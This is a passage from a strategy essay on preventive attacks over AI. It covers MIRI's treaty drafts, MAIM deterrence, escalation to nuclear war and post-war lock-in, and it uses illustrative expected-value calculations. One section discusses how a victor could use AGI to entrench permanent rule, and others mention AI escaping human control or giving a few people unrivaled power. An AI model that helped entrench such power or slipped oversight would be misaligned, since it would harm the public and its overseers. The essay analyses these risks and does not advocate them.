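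The second draft forbids governments from using an attack as a pretext to take territory or change a regime. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed the rules. But the grounds for attack are broad, because any AI development that exceeded the treaty's limits without the agency's authorization would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

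Under MIRI's agreement, the review would do little to restrain the two strongest countries, because the council decides by consensus and either of them could block a finding that it had attacked without good reason. Under either proposal, countries that never joined would not have promised to refrain from retaliation.

Neither proposal recommends war as a way to buy time. MIRI expects that frightened governments might attack one another's AI projects anyway, and proposes inspections and a way to settle disputes as an alternative. The delay would come from the agreement, and the threat of force would be meant to stop anyone who broke it or refused to join.

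### Is time gained by force as useful?

A three-year delay caused by an attack would probably do less for safety than one that governments had agreed on. The 2026 simulation, which estimated how long strikes on compute would delay AI, calls such delays "low quality". A country that had just lost its data centers would have good reason to disperse its most advanced projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control. It would also prioritize AI capabilities that could defeat the new threat, leaving less effort for safety.

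The attacker's security might suffer too. By attacking, it would show its rival that it was an immediate threat, so it could expect less restraint if the rival reached superintelligence first. It could spend the extra years trying to win a race it would probably still lose, or it could demand inspections "at gunpoint", which the rival would have strong reason to evade.

These effects could easily cancel the benefit. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Three peaceful years would bring it down to 14.6%. But if an attack made developers so secretive and hurried that this risk was 50% higher, it would be 21.9%, which is more than the original 20%. In this example, the attack reduces the risk only if it makes AI development less than 37% more dangerous.

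The simulation doesn't measure any of this, so it gives no estimate to compare with the 37%. The author also expects governments to take closer control of leading AI companies as their systems acquire military uses, with or without an attack. If the projects were already secret and under military control, an attack would do less additional harm.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives precedents for using force, and they offer some mixed evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq did not fully cooperate, and a bombing campaign followed in 1998, which fits the warning about inspections at gunpoint. Iran is a partial counterexample. In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but five years later Iran agreed to limit its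 nuclear program in return for relief from most UN sanctions.

But the United States left that agreement in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran and Iraq were also much weaker than the countries that attacked them. China and the United States could resist inspections far more effectively.

An attack would also leave much of the research running. Scher and colleagues want to restrict chips and research on AI methods because the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that research continued, ordinary computers might eventually be able to train a dangerous system.

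In one respect, though, a destructive war might create more time than the treaty. Scher and colleagues worry that if existing chips were left in place, a country could break the agreement and move quickly, whereas rebuilding the chips and their supply chain might take a decade or more. A war that destroyed the fabs could slow a country in the same way. But without inspectors, its rivals might not know how far it had rebuilt, and each country might hurry for fear that another was ahead.

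### War as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes war between great powers as a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely even if it does not directly cause one. Countries at war might develop more dangerous weapons, test new AI systems less carefully or stop sharing warnings about a pandemic. The harm from these choices might come years after the fighting ends.

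Suppose a war between the United States and China raised the later risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 12%. The chance of a good outcome would fall from 90% to 88%, a loss of about 2.2% of the future's expected value. At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, that is as bad as a delay of more than 22 years. A war that delayed AI by three years could therefore do most of its harm by making later AI more dangerous.

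Wars can also damage the institutions that would have to manage such risks. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, expects that a catastrophe that killed billions would leave a culture less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. It might also destroy existing democracies. He thinks the world is more democratic today than it would probably be if history were rerun, so the survivors could not count on democracy returning.

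His forecast is a judgment, but it fits the earlier finding that wars weaken courts and elections. It also concerns catastrophes far larger than a limited attack. Such an attack might damage trust between two governments without changing how their citizens live.

Some people hope that a disaster would work as a warning and make governments cooperate. MIRI lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the events that might create support for a treaty. MacAskill accepts that such warnings have some effect but doubts it is large. He points out that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. A war over AI might also make cooperation harder by convincing each side that it had needed more AI sooner.

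### Could a victor rule forever?

Past conquerors could not control the distant future because they died, their successors often wanted different things, and the institutions they left behind changed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at all kinds of thinking, could remove these limits.

Suppose one country won a war and became the world's only great military power. It could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the machines that served as police and soldiers. It could store copies of the original AGI in many places, and regularly load one to check that the versions in use still had the same goals. The rulers might also use technology to live much longer, or design new citizens, human or artificial, who would support the regime and never rebel, so the government would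 not need to spy on them.

A victor could make its rule permanent even if it did not have AGI on the day it won. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical dictator who at first can hold power for only ten years but uses them to secure another 20. AGI arrives before those run out and makes the rule permanent. Control of resources in space could have a similar effect. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the first country to seize the solar system's unclaimed resources might gain a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and could dominate its rivals without fighting them.

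An event counts as what Forethought calls persistent path-dependence if history could easily have gone another way, the event's effects last for a meaningful part of civilization's whole lifetime, and those effects predictably make the future better or worse. A war over Taiwan would probably meet the first condition, since nobody can be sure who would win. Whether it met the second might depend on whether AGI arrived while the victor was still ahead. The third is the hardest to judge, because people disagree about which victor would govern better over thousands of years, and the winner might change a great deal in that time.

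All three essays assume that AI will become powerful enough to enforce a government's wishes and that people can make it obey reliably. If alignment is as difficult as MIRI believes, a victor who tried to rule through AI might lose control of it, and humanity might go extinct. If AGI is far off, a victor's power could fade as earlier empires' power did.

### When part of the future is lost

Permanently losing part of the future's value can be as bad as a substantial risk of extinction. Bostrom once proposed that people trying to do the most good should maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule works well if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many futures would fall in between.

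In one example, terrorists have biological weapons, and governments could form a strong world government in response. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of every later year by 5%. The expected value of the future would then be 95% of what it could be, compared with 99% without the new government. Bostrom's rule favors forming the government even though doing so lowers the expected value.

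MIRI's treaty raises a similar concern, because governments would track researchers and concentrate AI chips in monitored sites. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They think racing ahead is more dangerous, since superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power.

The same reasoning applies to war. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a war changes these to *P′* and *K′*, the change in expected value has two parts:

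(*P′* − *P*) × *K* + *P′* × (*K′* − *K*)

The first part is the harm from making catastrophe more likely, and the second is the harm from making surviving futures worse. Suppose *P* is 90% and *K* is 0.5, where 1 is the value of the best future people could achieve. If a war lowers *P* to 89% and *K* to 0.45, the first part is a loss of 0.005 and the second a loss of 0.0445, almost nine times as large. A three-year delay at a discount rate of 0.1% a year would reduce the future's value by only about 0.0013. These inputs are invented, but they show how small the loss from delay could be compared with a modest permanent loss.

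MacAskill thinks humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century without losing nearly all the value of its future, but expects the future that follows to be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the whole risk of catastrophe. A war that lowered the 10% to 8% would do as much harm as one that reduced the chance of survival from 80% to 64%.

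A defender of Bostrom's rule might say that a reasonably good civilization would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. If so, a war's political damage would be temporary, and would delay progress without making the future permanently worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator might never care about doing good, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

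Another defense is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be. If most decent societies come close to that limit, the choice between them matters little. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad the future can be, so a victor who caused great suffering could still make it much worse.

The essay takes more seriously the possibility that the very best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones. A future without those uses would then be almost worthless by comparison. But several groups might divide the resources, and if one group controlled 30% and used its share as well as possible, the future would have about 30% of its potential value. A war that reduced that group's share to 20% would lose a third of this value, even if it did not make human extinction more likely.

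Human extinction may also be less final than it seems. Forethought suggests that another species could evolve to build a civilization on Earth if enough mammals survived, or that aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. If those civilizations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth perhaps 75% less than most people assume. The essay's probabilities are guesses, and the essay acknowledges that alien civilizations could be much worse than ours. This argument gives a weaker reason to worry about partial losses than the division of resources does.

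### The record after 1945

The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet many countries cooperated more closely after it than before. They founded the United Nations in 1945, and in 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbors agreed to share control of their coal and steel industries. Japan and West Germany became stable democracies. This is good evidence that a great war need not leave the world permanently less free or less cooperative.

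But the First World War also led to a new international body, the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second. Two wars are too few to show what usually happens. The outcome in 1945 also depended on who won. The United States was a democracy, and it could afford to help rebuild Europe. After a war between the United States and China, both governments might survive and remain hostile, unlike the German and Japanese governments in 1945.

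Wartime research can also leave lasting benefits. During the Second World War, the American government paid scientists and companies to improve radar and produce penicillin in large quantities. Both had important peacetime uses, and the government continued to fund research generously after the war. A future war could lead to better computer security or cheaper energy that people would go on using for decades.

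These benefits came from spending and organization, which governments can also provide in peacetime. The fighting hardly touched American laboratories, and some of them had gained scientists that German universities lost. The American record is therefore a poor guide to a war in which missiles hit the leading research centers on both sides.

Faster research would also have drawbacks if AI is dangerous. Wartime money helped produce penicillin in quantity, but it also paid for the atomic bomb, which the United States first tested in 1945, about three years after the army took over the project. Governments took until 1956 to agree on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970.

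## Could a limited attack grow into nuclear war, and does that risk deter it?

No nuclear-armed state is known to have bombed another's data centers, so any figure for the chance that such an attack would lead to nuclear war is a guess. The danger would probably deter a large campaign of strikes. It is less likely to deter covert sabotage, or a government that expects its rival's AI to leave it defenseless within a few years.

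### From data centers to nuclear weapons

Retaliation is the most direct path from a limited attack to nuclear war. In a chapter on preventing such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, doubts that damaging the attacker's own AI industry would be enough punishment. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own program to destroy the leader's. The victim would therefore have to threaten something the attacker valued more, and if it carried out that threat, the attacker might hit back even harder.

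Mueller expects nuclear arsenals to discourage large attacks because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Below some threshold, an attack would carry almost no risk of a nuclear response, but nobody knows in advance where that threshold is, perhaps not even the government that would have to respond.

In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can beat the side with the stronger army. A country that is losing the conventional fighting can still accept more risk.

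An attack might also disable more than the attacker meant to. Delaney warns in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a strike on it may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. The same computers might train a commercial model and analyze satellite images for the armed forces. If a strike disabled part of a country's warning system, its leaders would have to decide quickly whether the enemy had made a mistake or had begun to disarm them.

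Cyberattacks make that judgment harder. Fearon points out in his chapter that a commander whose equipment fails may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary fault caused the failure. He thinks this could make governments slightly more peaceful, because they would trust their own military plans less. In a crisis, it could have the opposite effect if a government mistook a routine failure for the start of an attack.

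Mueller assumes that states do not start wars by accident, and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. If that is right, misread intentions matter because they can lead a government to choose war for a bad reason, such as the mistaken belief that a strike on a few data centers is the start of an invasion.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A government might also fear that a rival's AI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless. Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second strike). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI might find a country's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile shield that stopped its retaliation. A country that expected this would have a reason to attack while its weapons still worked.

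Fearon thinks the fear is mostly unfounded. An attacker would have to destroy or block nearly every weapon at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering a bomb, many of which need no advanced AI. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They said one surviving submarine, which may carry as many as 200 warheads, would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

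Even a very capable attacker would struggle to rule out nuclear retaliation. If a country had 12 submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all 12 would be only 54%. The attacker would face a 46% chance that at least one submarine would survive and could destroy its cities.

A frightened government may not trust this reasoning, though. Winter-Levy worries about periods in which AI improves faster than a rival can adapt its forces. Some improvements, such as faster analysis of satellite images a country already collects, would be almost invisible from outside, so a rival could imagine a danger or miss a real one. Even then, Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack first.

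### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is an attempt to use the threat of attack as a restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, because a superintelligence built by the rival would endanger the great power whether or not the rival kept control of it. Each government, they argue, would know this and hold back. They say great powers are already in this situation, because large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and disrupt, and that governments should work to preserve it.

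The threatened actions escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

To keep disputes from escalating, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments make clear which projects would provoke which response, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that would let a rival tell a bid for superintelligence from a service for ordinary customers. Neither side would fortify its data centers, an idea taken from the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. The standoff is supposed to last only until governments have better ways to check on one another.

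Nuclear deterrence threatens a country with retaliation after it attacks, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes while a rival is still building its AI, before it has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore reject the complaint that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is.

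### Would governments know when to attack?

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that governments can follow one another's progress well enough. Spies and satellites can find data centers, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model developed far more cheaply than those of its American competitors. Arnold fears that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and needlessly sabotage it, or might miss a breakthrough and respond too late.

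False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a true bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90% of the true bids and 10% of the harmless projects. A government that attacked after every alarm would then hit a harmless project about 68% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They also expect governments to have time to react, and say that in most forecasts AI systems would need months or years, not days, to produce superintelligence after taking over AI research. They are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but a policy that relies on attacking at the right moment suffers more from it than one that does not. Governments have yet to agree on the inspections that would reduce that uncertainty.

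Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. A country could enlarge its AI projects in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, but argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. Delaney similarly argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that the uncertainty still makes it more careful.

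### Would they carry out the threat?

The possibility of nuclear war can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war, and if Washington expected this, their threat of sabotage would not restrain the United States.

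Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that a country that gives up its AI program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded. It may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. A determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. They consider a bid for total dominance an act of aggression, and sabotaging it self-defense. The country under attack would probably see itself as the defender too, which is one reason each side might feel justified in escalating.

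Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same estimates imply a 17% chance, which Delaney does not calculate, that China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down. Nuclear war would be most likely in that case, though not inevitable.

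Governments are most likely to carry out threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but covert sabotage may delay a rival by only a few months. The simulation of strikes on compute suggests that delaying a rival by several years would require attacks on dozens of sites, which a nuclear-armed country might treat as the start of a general war.

### What past conflicts reveal

Nuclear-armed states have fought one another directly on a few occasions, and three of these are especially informative.

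- **1969:** Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, less than five years after China's first nuclear test. Soviet officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and asked how Washington would react, but they never did so, and talks began that autumn.
- **1999:** Pakistani forces crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Hundreds of soldiers died on each side. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the dividing line, and Pakistan eventually withdrew.
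- **2025:** India and Pakistan exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days in May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Both hit military bases well inside the other's territory before agreeing to a ceasefire.

None of these conflicts led to nuclear use. The Soviet decision in 1969 is the closest precedent for MAIM, because the target was a program that could have changed the balance of power, and the country running it already had a few nuclear weapons. The clashes also suggest that leaders can show restraint while fighting a nuclear power.

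But three cases are little evidence of how large the risk is. If each conflict had carried a 30% chance of nuclear use, all three would still have ended without it about a third of the time. At 5%, that would happen 86% of the time, and at 1%, 97% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence for 1% over 5%. The stakes were also different. The Soviet Union could have lost a river island without serious harm, whereas a country on the verge of superintelligence might believe that its whole future depended on the buildings under attack.

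Attacks on countries without nuclear weapons are a worse guide to the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain couldn't either when Iranian drones hit their data centers. Ukraine's attacks on Russian airfields and on Yandex show that a nuclear power can be hit on its own territory and not use nuclear weapons. But Russia was fighting a weaker neighbor and had many other ways to respond.

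Wargames, in which officials and experts act out a crisis, can cover situations that have never occurred. They may reveal a choice that planners had overlooked, but they are a poor source of probabilities, because the designer picks the crisis and the players risk nothing. Even 20 games without nuclear use would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If each game had a 14% chance of nuclear use, all 20 would still end without it about one time in 20.

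Expert forecasts of nuclear war usually cover every possible cause over many years, so they don't isolate the chance that a limited attack on AI would escalate. Suppose experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within 20 years and a 10% chance of a limited attack on AI in the same period. Those figures would be consistent with any chance up to 50% that such an attack would escalate to nuclear war.

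### The attacker's calculation

A limited attack could cost the attacker in three ways. It might lose some of what it has today, its own AI development might fall behind, and the conflict might grow into a nuclear war that erases the future. Using the break-even formula for the delay, the expected cost is roughly

*A* + (1 − e^(−rd)) × *V* + *w* × *u* × *V*

Here *A* is the expected loss of present assets, *d* is the attacker's own delay in years, *w* is the chance that the attack leads to a general nuclear war, and *u* is the chance that such a war erases the future. As before, *V* is the worth of the future potential and *r* is the discount rate.

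If *w* is 5% and *u* is 10%, both illustrative values, the chance of erasure is 0.5%. For someone with a discount rate of about 0.17% a year, that is as bad as a three-year delay. At any higher rate, the delay is worse.

The 10% matches the most pessimistic of the earlier combinations of collapse and no recovery. With the middle combination, *u* falls to 0.3% and the risk of erasure to 0.015%. The three-year delay would then be worse than that risk at any discount rate above 0.005%.

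However, a nuclear war that does not erase the future could still delay it for a very long time. The table uses the first set of figures and assumes that recovery from such a war takes 100 years. Each entry is a share of *V*.

| Discount rate | Attacker's own three-year delay | Risk of erasure | Risk of a century's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
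| 5% | 14% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

An impatient government therefore still has reason to fear escalation, though it would fear losing its own AI progress even more.

A longer campaign would also be more dangerous than a single strike, so the attacker would have to accept more risk to get a longer delay. If each attack had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, and the attacker struck once a month to keep destroying new chips, the total risk would be about 11% after a year and 30% after three.

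### What a richer future changes

As *V* grows, the losses from delay and erasure grow in proportion, but *A* stays the same. Suppose everything the attacker has today is worth 1. Retaliation is certain to destroy 1% of it, and there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would destroy all of it, so *A* is about 0.06. The expected loss from erasure is 0.005 × *V*, which equals *A* when the future potential is worth 12 times what the attacker has now. If it is worth a thousand times as much, the expected loss from erasure is more than 80 times the expected loss of present assets.

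High hopes for AI don't necessarily deter a government from attacking, because the reward for attacking also grows with *V*. Suppose the attacker would lose half of its future if a rival became dominant, and a successful strike would make that outcome 10 percentage points less likely. Such a strike is then worth 5% of *V*. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the three losses in the table add up to only 1.2% of *V*, so attacking is worthwhile once *V* is greater than about 1.6. A government that expected less from the future would hold back to protect what it already had. At a discount rate of 1%, the losses come to 6.3% of *V*, so attacking is never worthwhile, however large *V* is.

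### Why governments might fight anyway

A theory of war has to explain why two sides might fight when both would do better to settle. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) begins with the puzzle that wars are costly yet keep happening.

Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would inflict losses of 0.1 on each, whoever won. War is then worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any split that gave each between 0.4 and 0.6. If the losses were 0.4 each, any split that gave each between 0.1 and 0.9 would be better for both than fighting. The danger of nuclear war raises the expected losses from fighting, so it should make an agreement easier to find.

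One reason the risk of nuclear war may not deter a limited attack is that governments have secrets and reasons to lie about them. A country that proved it could sabotage its rival's AI project would show the rival what to repair. If it revealed how close it was to superintelligence, it might invite an attack. Each side therefore has to guess how strong and determined the other is, and may demand too much.

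Another reason is that a rising power cannot commit itself to sharing later. Suppose the first country's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 10% in three years, when its rival gets superintelligence. A war then would be worth nothing to the first country, because its expected gain of 10% of the prize would only offset its losses from fighting. The rival could promise to share, but nobody could enforce the promise. The first country can therefore count on, at most, the whole prize for the next three years. If the prize provides its value evenly over time, that is worth 14% of the total at a discount rate of 5% a year, while fighting now is worth 40%.

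In this example, the country prefers peace only if its discount rate is above about 17%. Concern for the future normally encourages cooperation, because a country that breaks an agreement loses the benefits of later ones, but it encourages a country to fight when that country expects to become helpless. The insecure leader described earlier, with a discount rate of 22%, would keep the peace, while one who cared about future generations would attack. Drexler's argument that abundance weakens the motive for war does not apply here, because the weaker country no longer expects a share of it.

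The result holds only if the attacker doesn't expect to lose too much by fighting. If it expected to lose half the prize, war would be worth nothing to it even now. A limited attack is tempting because it might stop the rival's rise with a much smaller expected loss.

Governments could also try to remove the cause of the fear. Delaney suggests that the United States might build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that Washington would accept this limit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses models of the race to show that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, could create conditions for cooperation.

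Two other RAND proposals aim to make attacks less useful. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for AI industries that could survive an attack and keep working. A rival gains little by striking an industry that soon recovers. But resilience would reduce the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, and a government that could no longer slow its rival by limited means might consider more destructive ones.

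### What would hold leaders back

Some governments may not want to attack at all. Mueller's chapter points out that China might be content to let American companies build advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. But he also recalls Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, when desperate leaders chose a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse.

A short time horizon can make a leader more or less likely to start a war. A leader who may soon lose office has little reason to start or avoid a war for the sake of the distant future, and would care more about surviving the current crisis. An attack might look attractive if it would make them popular, or if backing down would end their career.

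Leaders would not bear most of the losses from a large nuclear war. A president may have a bunker, while people in countries that took no part in the decision could starve. A government that ignored those people would underestimate the harm it was risking, but it would still have a strong reason for caution because its own country could be among the first destroyed. In the earlier example, its chance of losing everything it cared about would be close to 5%, ten times humanity's risk of erasure.

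Nuclear deterrence can work even on a selfish government that doesn't care about the distant future, as long as it believes that escalation is possible. Some evidence suggests that scruples also matter. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' fear that the American public would not tolerate such an attack.

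Deterrence is weakest when leaders believe they can control what happens after the first strike. An attacker that puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.5% when it is really 5% underestimates the risk tenfold. MAIM's escalation ladder might prevent some misunderstandings by showing each side what to expect. It might also persuade a leader that the lower rungs are safe, even though the rival decides how to respond and may be under attack for the first time.
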